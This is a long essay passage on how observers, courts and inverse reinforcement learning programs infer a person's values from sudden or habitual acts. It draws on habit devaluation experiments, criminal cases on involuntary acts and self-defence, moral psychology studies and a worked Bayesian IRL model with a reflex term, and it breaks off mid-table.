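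The chick's chase is good evidence that it wants the food, because a chick with no appetite would presumably not bother. But an observer who assumed that these animals acted effectively to get what they wanted would absurdly conclude that the chick wanted to keep the food at a distance and that the pig preferred playing with coins to eating. The chase fails the test of breaking the link between response and outcome, but it might well pass the devaluation test. The last step in Balleine and colleagues' chain was similar in one respect, since it changed with the rats' appetite before they had learned anything new about the sugar.

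Innate reactions to danger can go wrong in the same way. A drowning swimmer may grab and climb on his rescuer, which makes it more likely that both will drown. Nobody concludes that he wants to drown. His struggling suggests that he wants to live, but it doesn't show what he wants to happen to his rescuer.

Such responses are not always completely rigid. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, reproduces the abstract of a study in which rats began to handle a lever that signalled food, as rats often do. The researchers then cancelled the food whenever a rat pressed the lever down. The rats pressed it less but touched it just as often. They had learned to reduce the force that lost them the food, but kept the rest of the response. A man who keeps hitting his friends might likewise learn to hit more gently long before he learned not to swing.

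### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty adapted the devaluation test for people. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips. Sixteen trained on one day and 15 on three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant, and returned to the keys for a test without rewards. The people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it. This was the first experiment to show that extra practice could make people behave like Adams's overtrained rats.

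Other researchers have struggled to repeat the finding that longer training produces stronger habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, all of which failed to show this effect.

| What participants worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
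| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Points that could win cinema vouchers | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and corn chips (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In every experiment, participants responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and those with longer training did so about as much as the rest. These results don't settle whether longer training makes a difference. In the last three experiments, the results were about four times as probable if extra training had no effect as if it had one, which is only moderate support for no effect. The results of the two avoidance experiments were barely more probable under one hypothesis than the other. The training may also have been too short, since one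 diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254.

A small difference in the instructions could also explain why Tricomi and colleagues' result did not recur. Tricomi and colleagues told participants only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. Those who trained for one day had therefore heard this just before the test, while the others had heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. If this difference explains the original result, people kept pressing because they were unsure what the experimenter wanted, not out of habit.

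Pool and colleagues repeated the experiment in several laboratories in 2022, and Gera and colleagues repeated it in a scanner in 2023. Neither group found an effect of longer training, but both noticed that most participants hardly changed their pressing after the devaluation, regardless of how long they had trained. They suggested that the task creates habits within one day, so two more days of training would add little.

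Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they did not have to eat it straight away and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full for fear of looking greedy, and others may have pressed because they were bored. In each case, the person would have been pressing for a reason that the experimenters had not allowed for.

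To prevent this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that earned money. After training, they told their 107 students that, because of a crisis, one of the two would now cost them money. Longer training again made no reliable difference. This time, 71 of the students clearly changed their pressing, and most of the other 36 changed it somewhat. The proportion who clearly changed was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what a theory of habit predicts.

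The students who disliked the devalued reward less also changed their behaviour less. The correlation was 0.32, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found weaker ones of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies. With correlations of this size, persistent pressing could also have other causes, and the researchers did not run a group with snacks for comparison. Still, the result is a strong reason for caution about dismissing behaviour as mere habit. To say that a response doesn't depend on what a person wants, an observer has to know what the person wants, and the questionnaire and bowl of M&Ms used in these experiments did not reliably establish that.

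### Habits under time pressure

People may form habits in the laboratory but suppress them when they have time to think. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, Hardwick and colleagues tested this by teaching people a response to each of four signals, some in a single session and others over four days. The researchers then changed the correct response for two of the signals and controlled how long people had to prepare. When people had very little time, those who had practised for four days gave the old response more often than those who had practised for one session, but this difference disappeared when they had more time.

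Luque and colleagues also found that a habit can slow correct responses. Their participants took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value, and the delay grew with training, but only under time pressure.

These experiments are the best human evidence that practice can make a fast response conflict with what a person is trying to do. They do not show that the person has stopped wanting the outcome of the new response, since the same people chose that response when they had more time. If Hardwick's findings extend to fighting, a fighter who punches a friend for suddenly grabbing him, but would have held back given another half second, acted from habit before he could act on his wishes.

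Speed alone does not explain all the results, because de Wit and colleagues gave people only 750 milliseconds to avoid a shock or a noise and still found no effect of training. Their task may also have been too easy because participants could decide in advance to ignore a signal, whereas Hardwick's had to replace one response with another. Du and Haith argued in 2025 that practice has more effect on which response people prepare than on whether they start to respond at all. They did not study fighting, but if their claim applies to the fighter, his training mainly determines that he punches rather than, say, drops his weight or twists free, and it might have less effect on whether he reacts at all. His choice of a punch would then be better evidence of his training than the fact that he moved.

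### Avoidance after the danger has gone

Defensive habits are harder to identify than food-seeking ones, because an animal that avoids danger does not find out when the danger ends. In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a severe shock. After the researchers turned off the shock, the dogs went on jumping for hundreds of trials. They may still have been jumping to avoid the shock rather than out of habit, because a dog that always jumped in time had no way of knowing that the shock was off.

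To rule this out, experimenters have to let the subject know that it is safe, which is much easier with people. De Wit and colleagues disconnected the electrode on one wrist in front of the participant. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the wrist that was still connected. Longer training did not significantly change this.

Franke, Melzig and Benke (2024), in *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training*, used a similar method and expected to find habits. Their 24 volunteers saw each signal 30 times and pressed a button that cancelled the shock four times in five. The researchers then unplugged one electrode, which made one signal harmless. Only one person kept pressing the button for that signal.

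The volunteers' startle reflexes were slower to settle than their button presses. In the first two trials after the electrode was unplugged, a burst of noise still made them blink harder during the now harmless signal than between signals. They also blinked harder during a signal that had always been safe, so they may have been generally anxious. By the next two trials, neither signal had this effect. From the start, their button presses had matched what they knew, so the presses were a better guide than the blinks to whether they thought they were in danger.

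Some people keep avoiding a danger that they know has gone. De Wit and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which, after long training, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder made more unnecessary avoidance responses than other people did. They think these people are more likely to have the same habits as everyone else, but less ability to override them, than to form stronger habits. The devaluation test cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak control, because either could make a person keep responding even if they no longer want the outcome.

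### What a trained blow reveals about the past

None of these experiments tested a fighter's practised punch, but it has features that make it more likely to be a habit. He has thrown it thousands of times in response to the same hold, over far longer than three days, and in the corridor he has almost no time to do anything else. If the punch is a habit, it is little evidence of what he wants now.

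The practised punch is better evidence of what he once chose to practise than of what he values now. It once had results that mattered to him, such as escaping from a hold, winning points or pleasing a coach. In an earlier example with invented numbers, 25 per cent of men who valued being able to fight would throw the practised punch, compared with 5 per cent of other men, a likelihood ratio of 5. If those are the values the men had at twenty, when they decided whether to train, the ratio may be different for their values at forty, which are what the observer wants to know about.

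Suppose half of a group of men valued being able to fight when they were twenty. At forty, 40 per cent of them still value it, and 10 per cent of the others have come to value it. So 80 per cent of the men who value it at forty also valued it at twenty, compared with 40 per cent of the men who don't value it at forty. If 25 per cent of the men who valued it at twenty would throw the punch, and 5 per cent of the others would, the ratio is 5. But when the men are grouped by what they value at forty, the figures are about 21 and 13 per cent, and the ratio is only about 1.6. The punch is therefore weak evidence of what a man values when he throws it at forty, though it is still fairly good evidence of what he valued when he trained at twenty.

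The past value that a habit reflects may also have been someone else's. A soldier's drill reflects what the army wanted from him, and a child whose father made him box may have practised only to avoid an argument. Even a man who chose to train may have cared about fitness or company and hardly at all about hitting people. How he has treated the habit since then is more recent evidence of his values. If he still goes to the gym every week to keep it sharp, he is choosing it again, unlike the retired boxer who has tried for years to get rid of his.

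### Testing habits outside the laboratory

A devaluation test could in principle show whether the fighter's punch is a habit. His trainer could tell him that he will now lose a point whenever he punches in response to a grab, then grab him sometimes with warning and sometimes without. If he held back when warned but punched when surprised, the punch would be a habit that he could control when he had time. If he held back in both cases, the punch would look goal-directed.

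This would still test punching in a gym, where he expects to be grabbed and is in no real danger. The outcome that matters in the corridor is his own safety, and no experimenter can or should make him stop wanting that. The nearest substitute is to remove the danger and make sure he knows it is gone, but someone who knows a grab is harmless may not react to it as he would to a real attack.

Ordinary behaviour is also hard to test this way, even when nobody could get hurt. Most actions have several outcomes, and an observer may devalue one that isn't the person's reason for acting. A man who keeps buying coffee after his doctor has told him to give up caffeine may have a habit, or he may like talking to the person who sells it. Actions also usually keep producing their outcomes after one is devalued, so a person who changes his behaviour may be learning from those outcomes instead of acting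 on what he already knew. Finally, researchers can't randomly assign people to repeat an action for ten years.

One field experiment came close to testing whether a habit tracks the value of its outcome. People who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not when they watched in a meeting room. The popcorn was equally stale in both places, so the setting probably prompted them to eat it. But the researchers had to rely on people's own reports of their habits, and people are not very good at noticing what they do without thinking.

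## How courts and ordinary observers judge sudden acts

After a fight, judges and juries have to work out from a single incident, and from what witnesses remember of it, whether the defendant acted at all. They can't repeat the fight to find out whether he would have held back given another half second. Their aim is to decide whether he is to blame, and his values matter to them only where they bear on that, as when prosecutors try to prove a motive. Their reasoning is still useful to ordinary observers, because lawyers have long had to distinguish acts from movements that merely happened.

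### The voluntary-act requirement

In *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), Lord Denning said that nobody should be punished for an involuntary act. He meant a movement that a person's muscles make while the mind has no control over them, and his examples included convulsions, spasms and reflexes.

The Model Penal Code (1962), which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for state laws, contains a similar rule. Under section 2.01, a person can be guilty only if his conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something he could have done. Voluntary acts do not include reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, or any other movement that does not result from the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

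Those last words mean that the law can treat the trained fighter's punch as voluntary even if it is pure habit. But a habit may reveal little about what he wants now, so an observer cannot assume that a legally voluntary act is evidence of his values. The untrained man's blow is harder to classify. Neuroscientists would call it a fixed reaction pattern rather than a reflex, and the code does not mention that category. His lawyer could argue that the swing did not result from his effort or determination, but a jury would have to decide that from the facts.

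### Shots that a wounded man could not remember

An Oakland jury convicted Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, of voluntary manslaughter for killing police officer John Frey. The California Court of Appeal reversed the conviction in *People v. Newton* (1970).

Frey had stopped Newton's car shortly before five in the morning on 28 October 1967, and a second officer, Herbert Heanes, joined him. Newton testified that Frey hit him in the face and drew a revolver. He said he then felt as though boiling soup had spilled on his stomach, heard shots, and remembered only a sensation of crawling until he found himself at a hospital. But a bus driver said Newton pulled a gun from his own shirt, struggled with Frey, and fired several shots into him as he fell. Heanes said he had shot at Newton's midsection but never saw a gun in Newton's hand. Bullets recovered from the two officers came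 from a single revolver of the type Frey normally carried.

A doctor, Bernard Diamond, testified that a bullet in the abdomen is very likely to cause a "profound reflex shock reaction", and that people shot this way often lose consciousness for up to about half an hour. He meant the body's reaction to the wound, not the pull on the trigger. Newton denied shooting anyone, but under this testimony he could have fired without being conscious of it.

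The judge at Newton's trial told the jury about diminished capacity, which is a partial defence, but not about unconsciousness, which is a complete one unless the defendant brought it on himself, for example by drinking. The appeal judges held that this omission was a serious error. In law, a person can be unconscious while he moves about and even fires several shots, if he is not aware of acting. The judges held that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Newton had been in this state, however hard his story might be to believe, but they did not find that he had been. Two later juries failed to agree on a verdict, and the prosecution dropped the case.

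An observer would learn little about Newton's values from the reversal, because the appeal did not settle whether he fired consciously. The shots could reveal a great deal if he fired them deliberately, but they were not choices if he was unconscious. The judges also cited cases in which the only evidence of unconsciousness was the defendant's statement that he could not recall the shooting. Such a statement is weak evidence, because people can forget what they did consciously, and a guilty person has an obvious reason to claim memory loss.

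### The robber's earlier choice

In March 1965, Robert Ryan robbed a service station in New South Wales with a sawn-off rifle. He pointed the loaded, cocked rifle at the attendant with one hand while trying to tie him up with the other. The attendant moved suddenly, and Ryan's finger pressed the trigger, killing the attendant. Ryan said he had not meant to fire. A jury convicted him of murder, and the High Court of Australia upheld the conviction in *Ryan v The Queen* (1967).

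The judges gave different reasons, which Justice Gaudron later compared in *Murray v The Queen* (2002). Chief Justice Barwick thought Ryan might have fired to hurt the attendant, to frighten him, or voluntarily but in a panic with neither aim, or his finger might have moved in a reflex. But Barwick thought the jury could also treat pointing the gun, rather than firing it, as the act that caused the death. Justices Taylor and Owen said nobody could separate the pull on the trigger from what came before it. Ryan had loaded and cocked the rifle, left the safety catch off, and kept a finger on the trigger in front of a man who might well resist.

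Justice Windeyer went further and said that terms such as "reflex action" do not apply to someone who has put himself in that position. If such a person presses the trigger in response to a sudden threat, the result is probable and foreseeable, and Windeyer called it voluntary in that sense. This may be a good reason to hold Ryan responsible, but it is a poor guide to whether pressing the trigger was evidence of his values. A cook may foresee that grinding pepper will make her sneeze without choosing to sneeze.

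Taylor and Owen's list is more useful, because Ryan did everything on it before the attendant moved. Almost anyone with a finger on a trigger might squeeze it when startled, but far fewer people would point a loaded rifle at a stranger. A robber who wanted only to frighten the attendant could have left the rifle unloaded.

Ryan's earlier choice about how to hold the gun can be much stronger evidence of his values than the shot itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of armed robbers who care little about a stranger's life would hold a loaded gun as Ryan did, compared with 15 per cent of those who care a good deal. The way he held the gun then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of his caring little. If half the robbers in each group would press the trigger when the attendant moved, the shot has a ratio of 1, and the combined ratio is still 4. The death makes the case far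 more serious but adds no evidence about Ryan's values.

His choice suggests that he was willing to risk a stranger's life for money, or that he never thought about the risk. It does not show that he wanted the attendant dead. Even a failure to think about the risk may be evidence of his values if, as Angela Smith argued about forgotten birthdays, what people notice depends partly on what matters to them.

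In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge a driver over deaths he caused during an epileptic seizure. Emil Decina knew he was prone to seizures but drove alone anyway. He had a seizure at the wheel, and his car killed four children. The court reasoned that he had chosen to drive knowing what might happen. That decision, unlike the seizure itself, was evidence of how much he cared about other people's safety.

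### Limits on tracing an act backwards

William Murray took a loaded shotgun from under his bed because, he said, he wanted to frighten Tony Celap into leaving his house. Celap's arm shot out, something hit Murray on the head, and the gun went off and killed Celap. This happened in Queensland, which defined murder more narrowly than the law that applied to Ryan, so Gaudron thought that presenting the gun might be manslaughter by negligence but could not by itself be murder. An observer would learn the same thing about Murray's attitude to risk under either definition.

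A jury at Murray's trial could also have concluded from the evidence that he had long felt considerable animosity towards Celap. That would be evidence of his attitude to Celap whether or not the gun had gone off. It might also make an intentional shot more likely, but would not show that this one was intentional.

The High Court of Australia ordered a new trial. Gaudron's reason was that the trial judge had asked the jurors whether they accepted Murray's version of events, instead of whether the prosecution had ruled it out. This burden of proof is another reason not to read a verdict as a finding about someone's character. A juror who thinks it 80 per cent likely that a shot was deliberate should acquit, even though she believes the defendant probably meant to fire.

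In *Koani v The Queen* (2017), the same court quashed another murder conviction from Queensland. The prosecution's alternative case to the jury allowed that the defendant's shotgun might have gone off through an unwilled act. So the earlier choice that mattered so much in Ryan's case does not always make an unwilled shot murder.

Later movements can be as informative as earlier ones. LEAP Legal Software's *2005 nswcca 72*, a note on a New South Wales appeal, describes a defendant who said his gun went off because he flinched. Justice Kirby observed that a flinch could explain at most the first of the three shots, since each required separate pressure on the trigger. The same reasoning would apply to a second blow in the corridor.

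Walking down a dark corridor is not much like pointing a loaded rifle, and the man made no earlier choice that reveals anything unusual about him. A visitor who hit an actor at a haunted house last year and returns this year without warning the staff has made a relevant choice. Her second blow may be as automatic as her first, but her decision not to warn them is some evidence of how much she minds hurting the actors.

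An observer who looks back far enough can trace almost any movement to some choice, such as a fighter's decision to take up boxing at twenty. That decision is evidence of his attitude to hurting people only if he could see at the time that it might lead to someone getting hurt. Observers also tend to overestimate how obvious a danger was once they know it led to a death, so they should try to judge the choice as if nobody had died.

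### What a defender instinctively thought necessary

A man who hits someone in the dark may also be able to plead self-defence. The leading case is *Palmer v The Queen*, which the Privy Council in London decided in 1970 (reported in 1971). According to CaseMine's *Understanding Jury Directions on Self-Defence and Excessive Force*, a Jamaican jury had convicted Sigismund Palmer of murdering Cecil Henry, and he had been sentenced to death. He appealed over what the judge should have told the jury about self-defence, and lost.

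Lord Morris nevertheless advised, in words later defendants have relied on, that a person under attack cannot "weigh to a nicety" how much force he needs. If he did only what he honestly thought necessary "in a moment of unexpected anguish", a jury should treat this as powerful evidence that his response was reasonable. Parliament put a version of this advice into section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, under which doing only what one "honestly and instinctively thought was necessary" is strong evidence of reasonable action.

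Section 76 would probably protect the man in the corridor if he honestly believed that an attacker had hold of him. He could rely on this belief even if it was mistaken and unreasonable, but not if the mistake resulted from his own drinking. The force would also have to be proportionate to the attack he thought he faced. According to the official *Explanatory Notes*, people are not expected to judge exactly what is called for "in the heat of the moment".

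Self-defence and reflex can both lead to an acquittal, but they imply different things about the defendant. A plea of self-defence accepts that he hit someone for a purpose, so the blow is evidence that he wanted to protect himself and was prepared to hurt an attacker to do it, whereas a plea of reflex denies that he had any purpose. The phrase "instinctively thought", from *Sigismund Palmer v The Queen*, fits self-defence better than reflex because it still requires a thought. Under the same case, jurors must acquit if they believe that the defendant acted in self-defence or are unsure whether he did, so an acquittal doesn't show which of these they concluded.

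Speed is some evidence of honest self-defence, because a man who hits at once has had little time to plan revenge. It is weaker evidence if he expected trouble, since people who have prepared a movement can start it almost as fast as a reflex. Speed is also poor evidence that he used the right amount of force, which may be why the statute deals with disproportionate force separately.

### A blow at the wrong person and a shot from the wrong weapon

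A case from Papua New Guinea resembles the corridor case even more closely than Ryan's does. In *Timbu-Kolian v The Queen* (1968), a man left his house after an argument with his wife and sat down in the dark. She followed him, still arguing, and he aimed a moderate blow at her with a stick. She was holding their baby, which he had no reason to suspect, and the blow killed the child. On appeal, the High Court of Australia set aside his manslaughter conviction.

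Timbu-Kolian's blow was not a reflex. It is evidence that he was willing to hit his wife, but not that he wished to harm the baby. The angry man in the corridor, who did not know whom he was hitting, is in much the same position. When a court excuses accidental harm, it does not mean the court finds anything good in what the person was trying to do.

In April 2021, Kimberly Potter, a Minnesota police officer with 26 years' experience, was trying to arrest a driver, Daunte Wright, when he got back into his car. She shouted "Taser" several times, but she had drawn her handgun, and she killed him with a single shot. In December a jury found her guilty of first- and second-degree manslaughter. As charged, these offences required recklessness and culpable negligence respectively, not an intention to kill. The judge sentenced her to two years.

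A psychologist who testified for Potter described an action error, in which a well-practised response replaces the intended one. On this account, she made the same kind of mistake as a commuter who sets out for the beach but turns towards the office. She pulled the trigger on purpose, believing that she held a Taser. Her shouts are much better evidence of what she wanted than the weapon in her hand, and both sides at the trial accepted that she had not meant to use the gun. The jury blamed her for an error that revealed no wish to kill, so blame can be a very poor measure of what someone values.

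### When children recognise a reflex

Jurors who judge whether an act was intended use a skill they began to learn in early childhood. In 1980, the psychologists Thomas Shultz, Diane Wells and Mario Sarda published experiments on how children distinguish intended actions from mistakes, reflexes and movements that someone else causes. In one task, a child tried to repeat a tongue-twister and got it wrong. In another, the experimenter tapped the child's knee so that the leg kicked. The children then had to say whether they had meant to do it.

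Three-year-olds could already tell mistakes from intended actions, but children did not reliably recognise reflexes until about age five. A mistake may be easier to recognise because the result differs from what the child was trying to do. When her knee jerks, she was not trying to do anything, so there is no such difference to notice. She has to understand that her leg can move without her deciding to move it.

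Birgit Lang and Josef Perner used the knee-jerk task again in 2002 with children aged about three to five. Children who understood that they had not meant to kick also tended to understand that people can hold false beliefs, even when the researchers allowed for age and verbal ability. This supports the idea that recognising a reflex depends on a more general understanding of minds. But a knee jerk is about as clear as a reflex can be. A defensive blow looks much more deliberate, and neither experiment shows that adults can tell whether it was.

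### Good impulses and bad ones

Adults judge good and bad impulses differently. In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (2003), David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey gave people short descriptions of good and bad acts. In one pair, a man smashed a car window, either deliberately or out of uncontrollable anger. In another, a man gave his jacket to a homeless man, either deliberately or out of uncontrollable sympathy. People blamed the man less for breaking the window if he acted on impulse, but they praised an impulsive gift about as much as a deliberate one.

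Pizarro and colleagues explained this by people's tendency to assume that the man would welcome his sympathetic impulses and reject his angry ones. In effect, people were applying Frankfurt's test and assuming the answer when it was not in the story.

Suppose the man in the corridor had instead thrown out an arm to stop a child stepping into the road. Many observers would attribute that to his good character and the blow at his friend to reflex, although both movements might take half a second. If both are equally automatic, that weakens both equally as evidence of his values. The observers could still be right to treat them differently if people who care about children throw out an arm more often than people who do not, while peaceable and aggressive people strike about equally often when grabbed.

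### Quick decisions as signs of character

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro asked people to judge two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. One man decided quickly and the other only after long thought. When both kept the money, people thought worse of the man who had decided quickly. When both returned it, they thought better of him. People took a quick decision as a sign that the man had felt certain, and a second experiment indicated that they took certainty as a sign that he had few conflicting motives.

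Impulsiveness therefore excused the man who broke the window, while speed counted against the man who kept the wallet. Anger overwhelmed the first man's control, whereas the second could have hesitated but felt no need to. Anyone judging a sudden blow has to decide which case it resembles. In the corridor, neither a kind man nor a cruel one has time for doubts, so a lack of hesitation does not show which he is. It would be informative if the man had recognised his friend, had several seconds to think, and still hit him without hesitating.

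Criminal law often makes the opposite assumption about speed. The judge at Newton's trial told the jury that first-degree murder requires deliberation and premeditation, so a killer who takes time to think commits the graver crime. Both approaches can be sensible, because a long plan to kill shows that the wish to kill survived reflection, while a long struggle over whether to keep a wallet shows that the person was reluctant to keep it. The time taken is therefore ambiguous unless the observer knows how the person spent it.

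An experiment with real money supports part of what Critcher and colleagues found. Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand reported in 2016 that players in an economic game trusted a partner more if he had agreed to help someone without first checking what it would cost him. That result applies only to good decisions. In both studies the person being judged had a choice to make, so neither tested how people judge a movement that might not have been a choice.

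### How observers work back from a choice to a preference

When people do see a choice, they can be careful about what they infer from it. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) suggests that observers start with a rough idea of how preferences lead to choices, then reason backwards from a choice to the preferences behind it. In the first experiment, participants looked at 47 choices, each made from up to five bundles of items such as sweets. Every chooser had taken a bundle containing item X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for X.

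The model assumes that each item has a utility, a number for how much the person likes it, and that the utility U of a bundle is the sum of its items' utilities. The probability of choosing bundle j is then

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(Uₙ)].

People usually choose the bundle they like best but sometimes choose another. Economists call this the logit model, and researchers in machine learning call the same assumption Boltzmann rationality. The observer combines this probability with what she believed beforehand, using Bayes's rule:

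P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice).

The denominator is the average probability of the choice across the preferences a person might have. Two of the 47 choices show why it matters. In one, somebody took a single sweet, X, when he could have had A, B, C or D. In the other, somebody took a bundle of X, A, B and C when the only alternative was D. Suppose, with invented utilities, that X is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bill, and every other sweet is worth 1 to both. Ann would choose X over the four other single sweets 65 per cent of the time and Bill 20 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. Ann would take the bundle 99 per cent of the time and Bill 95 per cent, a ratio of only 1.04. Nearly everyone would take four sweets over one, so that choice is almost no evidence of how much a person likes X.

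Participants' rankings agreed well with the model's predictions. Jern and colleagues then repeated and extended a 1974 study by Darren Newtson, in which people saw two choices and judged which gave stronger evidence of a preference. The model predicted those judgements too, including one that earlier theories could not explain. In a third experiment, participants did not expect the choosers to pick the best option every time.

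These results suggest that ordinary people understand, at least for sweets, why a response that nearly everyone makes is poor evidence about a person. They may not always apply this to sudden blows. Jern and colleagues describe pseudo-diagnostic inference, an error in which an observer asks how likely a behaviour is if the person has some trait but forgets to ask how likely it is if the person lacks it. For example, an observer might reason that a violent man would certainly have hit his friend in the corridor, and conclude that this man is violent, without asking whether a gentle man would have hit him too.

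The model's logit formula also treats the man's blow as a choice like any other. An observer who thinks his arm would have moved regardless of what he wanted has to add that to the model herself.

A brain-imaging study also suggests that judgments about values depend on choice. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues had volunteers learn about slot machines by watching artificial agents use them. Some agents shared the volunteer's tastes in food and others did not. The volunteers seemed to infer how much each agent valued the outcomes rather than simply copy its choices, and activity in part of the frontal cortex fitted this explanation better than imitation. Collette and colleagues note that models of this kind rest on the assumption that observed choices are goal-directed. The volunteers had no reason to doubt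 this, because the agents were choosing between slot machines rather than reacting to a sudden attack.

### Shared knowledge or a flattering assumption

Observers often agree that an angry outburst was not the real person, but they may be relying on a base rate rather than on knowledge of the person's values. Most people have lost their tempers and regretted it, and few have regretted a moment of kindness as much. An observer may therefore assume that a stranger would disown his anger, which is reasonable when she knows nothing else about him.

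Research on the "true self" gives a reason to doubt observers' judgments of character. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to say a behaviour reflected someone's true self if they considered it morally good. Their answers also depended on their own moral views. Two observers with different politics could therefore know the same facts about a man and disagree about who he really was, in which case at least one of them would be describing her own values rather than his.

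This does not show that every such judgement is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that nobody can infer what a person wants without some normative assumption, and observers could share the assumption that people are good at heart. If so, their agreement about the corridor comes from that assumption and is not independent evidence for it. Adding more witnesses who assume that the man would be horrified by what he did gives no further evidence that he would be.

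The assumption that a sudden blow is out of character does little harm when someone has hit a friend in the dark, because most people in his position really would be horrified. It could do great harm to a woman whose husband hits her whenever he is angry and apologises every time. If she and her friends treat each blow as out of character, they will never count the pattern as evidence, although the pattern is what would distinguish him from a man who was startled once.

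Researchers could test how far the assumption reflects knowledge of the people being judged by comparing it with those people's own accounts. They could collect real impulsive acts, good and bad, and ask each person a week later whether he was glad to have had the impulse. Strangers would then guess his answer from a description of the act. If they correctly identified both the people who stood by their anger and those who regretted it, they would know something about individuals. If they guessed regret every time, they might still be right about most people, but they would be wrong about anyone who was glad to have hit someone.

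## Inverse reinforcement learning on data that contain reflexes

People who see a man strike suddenly can conclude that he did not choose to, though they sometimes do so too readily. An IRL program can infer this only if its designer has allowed for unchosen movements in the formula that links what people want to what they do. The usual formula treats every recorded movement as a choice.

### The Bayesian calculation

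Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. They credit Ramachandran and Amir with putting IRL into Bayesian form in 2007. The program begins with a prior probability P(R) for each reward function R. It multiplies this by the probability that someone with those rewards would have done each thing the person did:

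P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Here a₁ is the action the person took in situation s₁, and so on, and the sign ∝ leaves out the denominator of Bayes's rule. The probability of each action comes from Boltzmann rationality, the rule that Jern and colleagues applied to choices of sweets:

P(a | s, R) = exp[β Q(s, a)] / Σ exp[β Q(s, a′)]

The sum covers every available action a′, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. They pick at random if β is 0 and almost always pick the best action if β is very large.

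Suppose the man in the corridor can either strike or hold back. Striking is worth 2 more than holding back if he is indifferent to his friend, and 2 less if he cares about his friend. If β is 1, an indifferent man strikes with probability 0.881 and a caring man with probability 0.119. One blow therefore favours indifference by a likelihood ratio of about 7.4, and three blows on separate occasions by about 403. If a program's prior probability of indifference is 10 per cent, it rises to 45 per cent after one blow and 98 per cent after three.

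These figures assume that the man knows whose hand it is, since otherwise his attitude to his friend could not affect his choice.

The formula does allow the caring man to strike 12 per cent of the time, but not because of a reflex. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute such apparent randomness to something the person knows and the observer does not, which would mean the caring man strikes when he has a private reason that makes it worthwhile. Ramachandran and Amir instead treat the randomness as error, so that he tries to pick the better action and sometimes fails. Under both readings he strikes less often the more he cares, whereas caring more does not make a reflex less frequent.

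### Adding a reflex to the formula

A designer can add a reflex controller that sometimes takes over from choice:

P(a | s, R) = w(s) F(a | s) + [1 − w(s)] B(a | s, R)

The controller determines the action in a fraction w(s) of the moments in situation s, and F(a | s) is how often it produces action a in those moments. B is the Boltzmann probability from the standard formula. F does not depend on R, because what the person wants does not affect the controller.

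Suppose the controller governs 95 per cent of the moments just after a grab and strikes in 80 per cent of those moments. The indifferent man then strikes with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.881 = 0.804, and the caring man with probability 0.766.

| | Every blow is a choice | A reflex governs 95% of such moments |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent man strikes | 88.1% | 80.4% |
| Caring man strikes | 11.9% | 76.6% |
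| Likelihood ratio after one blow | 7.4 | 1.05 |
| Likelihood ratio after three blows | 403 | 1.16 |

A program that began at 10 per cent would now end at just over 10 per cent after one blow and 11 per cent after three.

The same formula can understate the evidence from a deliberate attack. Suppose a man resents his friend, waits for him to touch his shoulder, and hits him on purpose. If the probability that a reflex governs such a moment is set at 95 per cent, the program uses a ratio of 1.05 when it should use 7.4. It would then take about 41 attacks to produce as much evidence against the man as the standard formula gives after one.

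A designer can limit this error by making the controller's share depend on the situation, as the formula allows. If the reflex's share falls to 5 per cent once the man has seen his friend's face, the ratio for a second blow is about 5.7.

### Why more grabs do not reveal the reflex's share

If the situation is always the same, the program cannot learn the controller's share from the man's responses, however many grabs it observes. The responses give it only one number, how often he strikes, while the formula has three unknowns: the controller's share, how often the controller strikes, and how much more striking is worth to the man than holding back. Very different men can therefore have the same strike rate.

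| The man | Reflex's share | How often the reflex strikes | Value of striking minus holding back | Strike rate | Strike rate if striking is worth 4 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no reflex and rather wants to strike | 0% | – | 1.4 | 80% | 7% |
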